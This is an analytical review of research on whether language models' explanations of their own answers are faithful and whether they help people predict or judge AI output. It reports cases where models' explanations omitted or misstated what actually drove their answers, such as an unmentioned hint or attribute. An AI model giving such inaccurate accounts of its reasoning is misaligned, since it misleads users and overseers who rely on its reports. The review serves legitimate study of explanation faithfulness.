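Researchers call the ability to predict a model's answers *simulatability*. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed judging explanations by it in 2017. In 2020 Peter Hase and colleagues compared predictions made with and without the explanation, so that an explanation gets no credit for what the observer would have guessed anyway. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2024) tested language models' explanations on changed versions of the original question, but measured accuracy only with the explanation. Mayne and colleagues combine the two approaches:

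1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a counterfactual, which is a similar question with some details changed.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question, the answer and the counterfactual. It predicts the first model's answer to the counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the counterfactual, which shows whether the predictions were right.

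The invented explanation for the heart patient left out his age, so a predictor that read it would expect the same diagnosis for a similar man over 60. If the model gave the older man a different diagnosis, the explanation would have misled the predictor.

The score is the *normalized simulatability gain*:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them. The gain is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or one third, which means the explanations removed a third of the errors. A rise from 91% to 94% would also be a gain of one third. A gain of 1 means that every prediction was right with the explanations, 0 means that they didn't help, and a negative gain means that they made the predictions less accurate.

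The score depends heavily on the choice of counterfactuals. Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method that changes one detail at a time, but it produced unrealistic cases, such as an executive on a very low salary and a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. Counterfactuals that differ too much from the original cause a different problem. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. The counterfactual asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, an observer has to know what the model believes about dollar bills, which were irrelevant to the original question and so aren't in the explanation. Mayne and colleagues mostly avoided both problems by using real records that differed from the original in at most two features.

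### Eighteen models, seven datasets

They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each of seven datasets supplied 1,000 pairs of questions. Six datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income and bank marketing, and the seventh consists of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers averaged the results over five predictor models. These are some of them:

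| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations helped predict the behaviour of all 18 models, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Within the Qwen 3 family, gains rose with each step up in model size, but this pattern did not hold among the proprietary models, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. More reasoning before the answer made little difference. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation written for the user helped prediction more than the reasoning trace, which was about five times as long. This may be because the explanation lists what mattered, while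 the predictor has to find it in the trace.

The gain varied more between topics than between most models, from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Some models' explanations of their moral choices made predictions worse on average, with Gemma 3 12B scoring −30.4%.

An explanation can help a doctor predict a model's diagnosis without helping the doctor diagnose the patient correctly. No model diagnosed more than about 61% of the heart patients correctly, so a doctor who learned to predict these models perfectly would predict their wrong diagnoses as well as their correct ones.

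Part of the gain comes from countering the predictors' tendency to expect a changed answer when they see a changed question. Without explanations, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations cut this to 18.2%. They do correct an error, as Mayne and colleagues say, but almost any text that made the original answer look well founded might have the same effect. The two most accurate predictors showed less of this tendency, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

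### When every predictor was wrong

After reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, the lowest rate, and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the highest. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", which is a little strong, because the count includes cases in which the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation.

In one of the clearest examples, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car with failed brakes would go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and women. Under its stated principle, GPT-5.2 should have gone straight on again, but it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Each model answered each question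 only once, so a single pair like this could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair.

The wider results mostly don't support the impression from such cases that models hide their social biases. On the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. On the breast cancer questions, they were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble explaining how they use the details most relevant to the task. One exception is an income case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned neither race nor marital status, although its answer changed when they did.

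A model that answers inconsistently is also hard to predict, however good its explanations are. To see how much this mattered, the researchers had two models answer the counterfactuals many times. A predictor that always gave the model's most common answer would have scored 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations scored about 35% for each model, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

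### Another model's explanation of the same answer

If almost any sensible explanation helps a predictor, better predictions don't show that a model's own explanations contain special information about that model. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Sonnet's listed low pay, a junior position, age and education. In a counterfactual version of the case, the employee had more education and had been there longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors got a model's new answer right when they read that model's own explanation, but all five were wrong when they read the other model's.

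| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) A model's own explanation was better in every model family, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. The researchers take this as evidence that models have *privileged self-knowledge*, which an outside observer lacks.

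The differences are small, however, and they are in points of normalized gain, not accuracy. If predictors are right about 70% of the time without an explanation, 1.7 to 4.3 points of gain raise accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points, or one more correct prediction in every 80 to 200. The table also shows that another model's explanation gave about nine tenths of the benefit. Nisbett and Wilson similarly said that the reasons people give for a choice are often ones an onlooker could have supplied.

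Reasoning models have another advantage, because they can reread their own trace when they write an explanation. Their explanations might be better only for that reason. But the trace can't account for the whole margin, because models without one had a margin too. The Gemma 3 models don't write traces, and their margin was 1.7 points, the smallest of the five. When the researchers exchanged explanations between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off, the margin was 8.9 points for GPT-5.2, with wide uncertainty, and 3.4 for Sonnet.

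A bigger weakness is that the comparison explanation came from a model that was explaining its own answer and had never studied the model whose behaviour the predictor was trying to guess. That explanation could be worse simply because the two models weigh salary and education differently. The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that a model's explanation carries some information specific to that model. It could do so even if the model has no access to how it reached a particular answer. If training has made a model give weight to salary, for example, that tendency could shape both its predictions and its explanations of them.

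### Messier questions

All of these results come from yes-or-no questions or choices between two options, and six of the seven datasets are tables turned into sentences. The gains are also averages, so someone who relies on one explanation of one decision could still be misled. The method also cannot score an honest admission of uncertainty. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily", and checking this would have required asking it the same question many times.

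Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked at less orderly behaviour. Their software runs a model on prompts that mostly come from real conversations, picks out unexpected responses, and has another model investigate the cause by editing the prompt. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. The investigator traced the mistake to the names "max" and "min". After it renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

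In cases like these, predictors did no better with explanations from a small or a large Qwen model than with the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from the positive results of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A patient record has a short list of features to cite, while a long conversation has many possible causes for the model's behaviour, and the model may not mention the one that matters.

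Inspecting the model's internal activity did not help either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading Gemma's activity, including an activation oracle, which answers questions about that activity in sentences. Their score was how often Opus gave a true claim about an edit's effect a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. When they examined why one of the tools did not help, they found that its descriptions often mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but included a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

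### Human predictors

Explanations are usually meant for people, who may use them differently than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without seeing its explanation and then after seeing it.

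Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The two-point rise in accuracy is a normalized gain of about 5% and amounts to 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. People's accuracy rose slightly for five of the seven ways in which the researchers varied the questions, stayed the same for one and fell slightly for one. Hong and Roth's claim that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and models is too strong for the people.

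Models that did the same task gained far more, about 15 percentage points for a strong predictor and 30 for a weak one. Part of this gain may come from how answers were scored. The models could decline to predict an answer if they judged that they had too little information, and without explanations the weak one scored 40.5% on one set of questions, below the 50% that guessing would give. This suggests that declining counted as an error, in which case an explanation could raise the score just by making the model willing to guess. A model's predictions also matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time. Results with model predictors are therefore weak evidence of what people would learn from the same explanations.

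The volunteers' comments show how explanations helped or misled them. One volunteer had to predict GPT-4's view on whether few American students are guaranteed lunch at school. The explanation of the earlier answer mentioned free and reduced-price lunches for eligible students, and the volunteer applied that directly. Another volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this second case as an example of a persuasive detail drawing someone away from a correct prediction.

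The study was small, and GPT-4 is much older than the models in the 2026 experiments. A newer model's explanations might help people more, but we can't infer that from those experiments because they used models rather than people as predictors.

### Counterfactuals that the model writes itself

A model can also make the prediction for the reader by stating what change would have reversed its answer. The CJEU suggested that lenders could explain their decisions this way. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten open models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. Each model labelled a text, for instance as a positive or negative film review. It then edited the text as little as possible to reverse its own label, and finally labelled the edited version. The explanation counted as faithful if the label changed:

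flip rate = edits that changed the model's label / all edits

Larger models did better, with the flip rate rising by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. The edits generally stayed close to the original text.

The researchers also measured what share of the edits fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the label. When they had the model name its main evidence before editing, this share rose but the flip rate fell. The extra step made the explanations more plausible, since they looked more like human reasoning, but less faithful to what the model would do.

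A successful flip doesn't require self-knowledge, though. Anyone can expect that changing "dull" to "gripping" in a film review will change the verdict of most readers and most models. The flip rate is better evidence of self-knowledge where the model's standards differ from other people's. Each explanation of this kind also covers only one changed input, while a loan applicant may want to know about several possible changes.

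### Training models to predict themselves

Developers could also train models to make accurate claims of this sort. One difficulty is that training changes the model. If the training examples describe how the model behaved beforehand, it might learn to describe that behaviour instead of its current behaviour.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this need not happen. They gave Qwen3-8B questions with a hint and trained it to state how its answer would change without the hint. The correct statements came from the original model's behaviour, and the researchers never updated them. Training minimised

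Loss = −log *P*( *e* | *q* ) + *λ* · KL( original answers ‖ current answers )

averaged over the training examples. Here *q* is the question about the hint and *e* is the correct statement, so the first term rewards accurate statements about the original model. KL measures how far the model's answers have drifted from the original ones, and *λ* sets how heavily to penalise the drift.

The trained model's behaviour still drifted somewhat from the original's. Where the two models behaved differently, the trained model's statements could match only one of them. They matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on the hint questions, 82% on moral judgements of stories from Reddit and 63% on whether it would refuse a request. If the model had merely memorised its training examples, its statements would have matched the original's behaviour more often than its own. This did happen when the model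 was trained without the penalty on drift.

The model also described behaviour that nobody had trained it to describe. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions without asking it how hints affected its answers. It then stated the effect correctly for 90.5% of those questions, and for 79.8% of nonsense questions it had never seen. When they altered the model's internal activity, changes that shifted its answer tended to shift its statement in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the version trained without the penalty). This suggests the statements draw on some of the same processing as the answers.

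These tasks were narrow because each model learned about only one kind of influence and was asked specifically about it. A doctor who asks why a model diagnosed heart disease usually doesn't know which influence to ask about.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a much wider range of behaviour, using the results of their prompt edits. They showed a model one of its own responses and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt, such as renaming "max" and "min", would change the behaviour. Training improved the models' predictions on new cases, conversations from a different source and planted hints, none of which had appeared in training. On the first two, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations.

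The improvement on hints was uneven. In one test, a user gave an opinion on a moral question before asking for the model's. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and in 9% of those where it didn't. On multiple-choice questions with hints, the figures were 83% and 53%, so it still predicted many changes that didn't happen. By contrast, even after training, a much larger Qwen model predicted a change in only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its answer.

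The same researchers ran the comparison missing from the experiment with swapped explanations by letting the outside model study the model it had to predict. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on equal amounts of data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign of privileged self-knowledge. This is compatible with the result from Guo and colleagues, which shows that a model's statements can follow changes in its own behaviour but doesn't show that an outsider with the same evidence would do worse. Other experiments with planted hints have had mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that on varied tasks a model may need far more data about its general habits before any private information makes a difference.

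Answering yes or no about a proposed edit is easier than finding the cause of an answer. Training models to write full explanations instead produced mixed results. The larger Qwen model improved from 59% to 68% correct at identifying whether a hint had driven its answer, but the smaller one did not improve. On new cases from ordinary conversations, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The explanations confidently named specific edits that often did not have the claimed effect.

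## Whether explanations help people judge AI answers

A doctor who reads a model's explanation usually has to decide whether to accept its diagnosis. Predicting the model's diagnosis of another patient is a different skill, though it may help with that decision. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident but hardly more accurate after reading GPT-4's explanations, which would be dangerous in someone choosing a treatment. Other experiments directly test how people decide whether to accept an AI's answer, by comparing those who see only the answer with those who also see an explanation.

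### Eight exam problems, half of them answered wrongly

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each participant judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems were correct, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

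The researchers put 25 people in each of five groups:

- One group saw only the problem and the answer.
- One also saw R1's full reasoning trace.
- One saw a short summary of the trace, which is closer to what most commercial chatbots display.
- One saw a one-sided explanation, in which a different model, DeepSeek-V3, argued that the answer was correct.
- One saw a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek-V3 argued both for and against the answer.

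One problem was to evaluate an integral, and R1's answer, π²/4 − 2, was correct. The one-sided explanation gave a worked solution. The two-sided one also gave a worked solution, then listed possible mistakes, such as a slip in one step that would lead to π²/4 + 2. It presented these only as possibilities, so participants still had to work out whether R1 had made any of them.

### What false trust measures

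Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Someone who accepts five answers, two of them wrong, has a false trust of 40%.

| What participants saw | Answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% |
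| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% |

People accepted more answers when they saw a trace or a one-sided explanation, but the paper's table shows that false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. This contradicts the paper's claim that traces and post-hoc explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone. A footnote acknowledges this and suggests that people with little knowledge of a subject can't tell right answers from wrong ones when they see only the answer. That may well be true, but it would mean the explanations gave them something useful.

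False trust can fall even when people accept more wrong answers, as long as they also accept enough extra right ones. The share of wrong answers that people accepted is therefore more informative. It follows from two other results in the paper: recall, which is the share of right answers accepted, and accuracy, which is the share of all judgements that were correct. Because half of the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers rejected. Rearranging gives

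wrong answers accepted = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

With a reasoning trace, the share is 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552, or about 55%. The paper also reports the share directly, and its figures differ from the derived ones by at most about one percentage point.

| What participants saw | Recall | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | Wrong answers accepted (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
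| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52.2% | 51.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.4% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 60.4% | 46.9% | 46.9% |

People who saw a trace accepted about 15 points more of the right answers and roughly the same share of the wrong ones. This doesn't fit the abstract, which describes both traces and post-hoc explanations as persuasive without being informative because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The description fits one-sided explanations better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by four or five points, though they also raised acceptance of right answers by about 14.

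People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw the two-sided explanation, which Palod and colleagues also call the only kind that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But people were just as accurate with a trace, and those who saw summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than those who saw the answer alone.

### What groups of 25 can show

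Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Two groups of that size would have to differ by roughly 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and by more if each person's judgements tend to be alike. The two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about seven points, and reliably detecting a real effect of that size would take about 180 people per group. The only differences near 14 points were improvements, in which people accepted more right answers when given a trace or a one-sided explanation.

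The paper reports no significance tests, so the study can't establish which kind of explanation is best. It is reasonable evidence that a trace or a one-sided argument makes people accept more answers, and a good reason to test two-sided explanations on more people.

The ranking also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the published rates, they would have judged 72% of answers correctly with a trace, 66% with a two-sided explanation and 59% with the answer alone. When errors are rare, rejecting right answers lowers people's accuracy more than accepting wrong ones does. The researchers chose a 50% error rate so that participants would have to decide when to trust the model.

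### Liking an explanation and judging well

After each judgement, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes in 83.0% of cases for one-sided explanations, 72.4% for two-sided ones, 64.0% for summaries and 56.5% for full traces. These ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness, because the most popular explanations came from DeepSeek-V3, which had not produced the answers, and the least popular, the full traces, were the only text R1 had written while working on the problem. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Manasi Sharma and colleagues (2024), in which people who saw responses in isolation rated those with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

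Helpfulness ratings were also a poor guide to how well people judged answers. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% accepted and 66.7% judged correctly when they did not. This doesn't prove that the helpful traces misled them, because they gave the rating after judging the answer, and accepting an answer may lead people to rate its reasoning more favourably. For two-sided explanations, accuracy was higher among those who found them helpful (64.0%) than among the rest (50.9%).

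### When people know something the AI does not

The exam participants had to rely on the AI because they had less knowledge than it did. But a doctor often has information the model lacks, such as how ill a patient looks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) studied this kind of situation with 752 people who acted as hiring managers.

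For the first 20 candidates, participants saw scores for education and experience, along with ten past hiring decisions to learn from. For the next 20, they also saw a score for personality fit, which counted most in the formula that determined the correct decision. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had that score, and the researchers told participants so. Each participant decided alone first, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a brief version of the AI's reasoning, and a third saw the recommendation with an extensive version.

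| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, next 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy between the two halves, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups disagreed with the AI more often once they had the personality score, and their decisions became much more accurate. But people who saw the AI's reasoning disagreed less often than those who didn't, and their accuracy rose by two to three points less. The length of the reasoning had no clear effect on how often people agreed with the AI.

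These participants may have gained less partly because they started from a higher level. The gain is the change from the first half to the second, and in the first half the AI was more accurate than an unaided person, so people who agreed with it more often did slightly better. The smaller gain therefore doesn't show that these participants ended up making worse decisions. The experiment does show that reasoning made people defer more to an AI that they knew lacked the most important fact, even after they had committed to their own decision.

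The text they read was also more persuasive than a typical reasoning trace. The researchers had a model rewrite Gemini's reasoning. They asked for three reasons supporting the decision in the extensive version and an unambiguous conclusion in the brief one. One text argues against a candidate because the company had earlier turned down someone with the same experience and a better degree. The rewritten text reads much like a one-sided explanation, so the results may not apply to a raw trace that includes doubts and abandoned ideas.

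### Missing steps and confident wording

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice faulty reasoning in an AI system's explanation. Each of 800 participants read one explanation of a moral judgement. To produce it, a model was given a picture and a short description of a social situation, reasoned in writing and called the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers left some explanations intact and altered others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

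| Explanation | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About two thirds of readers caught a contradiction or an invented detail, but most overlooked a missing step. Those who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read an intact explanation (3.12 against 3.23), while those who spotted one trusted it much less (1.99). People who dislike a verdict may be quicker to find fault with the argument for it, so the researchers caution that this doesn't show that agreeing with a verdict makes people less attentive.

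Missing steps were also the most common flaw when the researchers examined explanations by six current models. Some of these gaps may be harmless, since people leave out steps that seem too obvious to mention. Readers can find a missing step by thinking through the argument. But if a model leaves out that a professor's opinion changed its answer, as many did in the hint experiments, this check may not reveal the omission, because the argument may be complete without it.

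Park and colleagues also varied the wording, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in hedged explanations and phrases such as "without doubt" in confident ones. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, and the difference was largest for missing steps. Agreement and trust hardly changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, the percentages appear to include intact explanations, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. The study also can't show whether people made worse decisions, because many of the moral questions have no agreed answer.

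### Two experiments from 2020

Researchers found similar problems before ChatGPT, in experiments where the explanations were lists, examples or rules rather than prose written by the model. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 photos of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave recommendations that were right three times out of four. Each came with either a list of the main ingredients the AI recognised or four photos of meals presented as similar.

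Explanations improved people's decisions in the experiment, which is known for its warning about popular explanations. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its bare recommendation and 74% when it also gave an explanation. (Only 19 people were in the group with a bare recommendation, so the last difference is uncertain.) The warning concerns ingredient lists, the kind of explanation most people preferred and trusted. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 48% of the time with a list and 63% with photos. Overall accuracy was about the same with both, but with a less accurate AI, people would have made more mistakes with lists than with photos.

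In a separate experiment, participants predicted the AI's decision instead of making their own, and most preferred the photos. The researchers suggest that predicting forces people to study an explanation, while someone making a decision can ignore it. An explanation that helps people predict a model therefore may not help them decide. When 11 more people thought aloud while making the decisions, most also preferred the photos. The researchers suspect that talking made them think harder, much as Ericsson and Simon said that explaining their steps can change how people do a task.

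Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared people's decisions with no AI, with a bare prediction, and with a prediction plus a rule that explained it. The 300 participants judged either whether a person had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. On the income question, people were more accurate with a bare prediction than with no AI, and adding the rule didn't improve their accuracy further by a statistically significant amount. On reoffending, neither the prediction nor the rule significantly changed accuracy. The explanations also didn't make people follow the AI more often.

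The researchers point out that without the group that saw only a prediction, they could have credited the explanation with a benefit that came from the prediction. The AI was usually more accurate than the participants. Of the 200 people who saw its predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the predictions they received, and only four of those 14 had seen explanations.

### When a check is cheaper than solving the problem

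An explanation is most useful when checking it takes less work than solving the problem. To check an AI's claim that 8,633 is not a prime number, a reader would have to try many possible factors. If the explanation includes 89 × 97 = 8,633, the reader can check the claim with a calculator in seconds. This works even if the model didn't find the answer that way, so an explanation can help someone judge an answer without being faithful to how the model reached it.

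The experiments fit this account. In the food study, the AI once mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a row of photos of fries made the mistake easy to see. Park and colleagues' readers could check invented details against the picture, and most of them noticed them. Errors in an integral are much harder for a high-school graduate to find. With 25 cents at stake and about 20 minutes for the whole study, it was sensible to accept a plausible answer without checking every line.

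How much an explanation helps also depends on what the reader already knows. Palod and colleagues asked participants before each problem whether they could solve it. Those who said they could judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time when they saw only the answer, and no kind of explanation improved on that. Those who said they couldn't were right 46.7% of the time with the answer alone and 58.9% with a trace. These subgroups are even smaller than the original groups, but it makes sense that explanations help most when people can follow an argument they couldn't have produced.

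In medicine and lending, explanations often don't help people judge an AI's answer because the explanations are hard to check. "The flat ST segment can be a sign that the heart is short of blood" is easy to read, but checking whether it justifies a diagnosis for a particular patient takes about as much expertise as making the diagnosis. *In Search of Verifiability*, a review by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, concludes that explanations "rarely enable complementary performance", in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

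### Opposing arguments, inconsistencies and sources

Some designs try to make people more critical instead of more confident. The two-sided explanation is one, and its low rate of wrongly accepted answers is promising but unproven. However, a model can argue against any answer, including a correct one, so a reader who can't tell a real objection from an invented one may reject good answers.

Another approach is to give people something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with general-knowledge questions. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reports that explanations in that experiment made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made them rely less on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. Visible inconsistencies in an answer also made people less likely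 to accept it when it was wrong. Readers can notice a contradiction, and treat it as a warning sign, without knowing the subject.

It is easier to make people rely less on AI than to help them judge when to rely on it. A warning that made people reject every answer would prevent overreliance, but it would also make the AI useless. Jessica Bo and colleagues tested several interventions, such as a permanent disclaimer and marks on words where the model's uncertainty was high. These reduced overreliance, though they sometimes slowed people down, but did not reliably help people accept right answers while rejecting wrong ones.

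In everyday use, AI answers seldom include a link that people could follow. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) reports on 368,644 real exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable answer. Of those answers, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. The software that detected these appeals was often wrong, and some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved, but the paper still estimates that appeals to authority were at least ten times as common as links.

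Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. When the saved conversation included a reasoning trace, users in one collection leaned towards disputing the answer, while those in the other leaned towards asking for support. These are only associations, and we can't judge whether the questioning was justified because the records don't show which answers were correct.

Even detailed evidence may not change what people do. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built a tool that splits a language model's answer into separate claims, matches each to evidence in scientific papers, and marks unsupported claims and relevant findings the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers edited text written by a language model, once with this tool and once with ordinary citations. The tool significantly lowered the researchers' trust in the model, but they changed its text no more than they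 did with ordinary citations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to the effort that rewriting would have taken.
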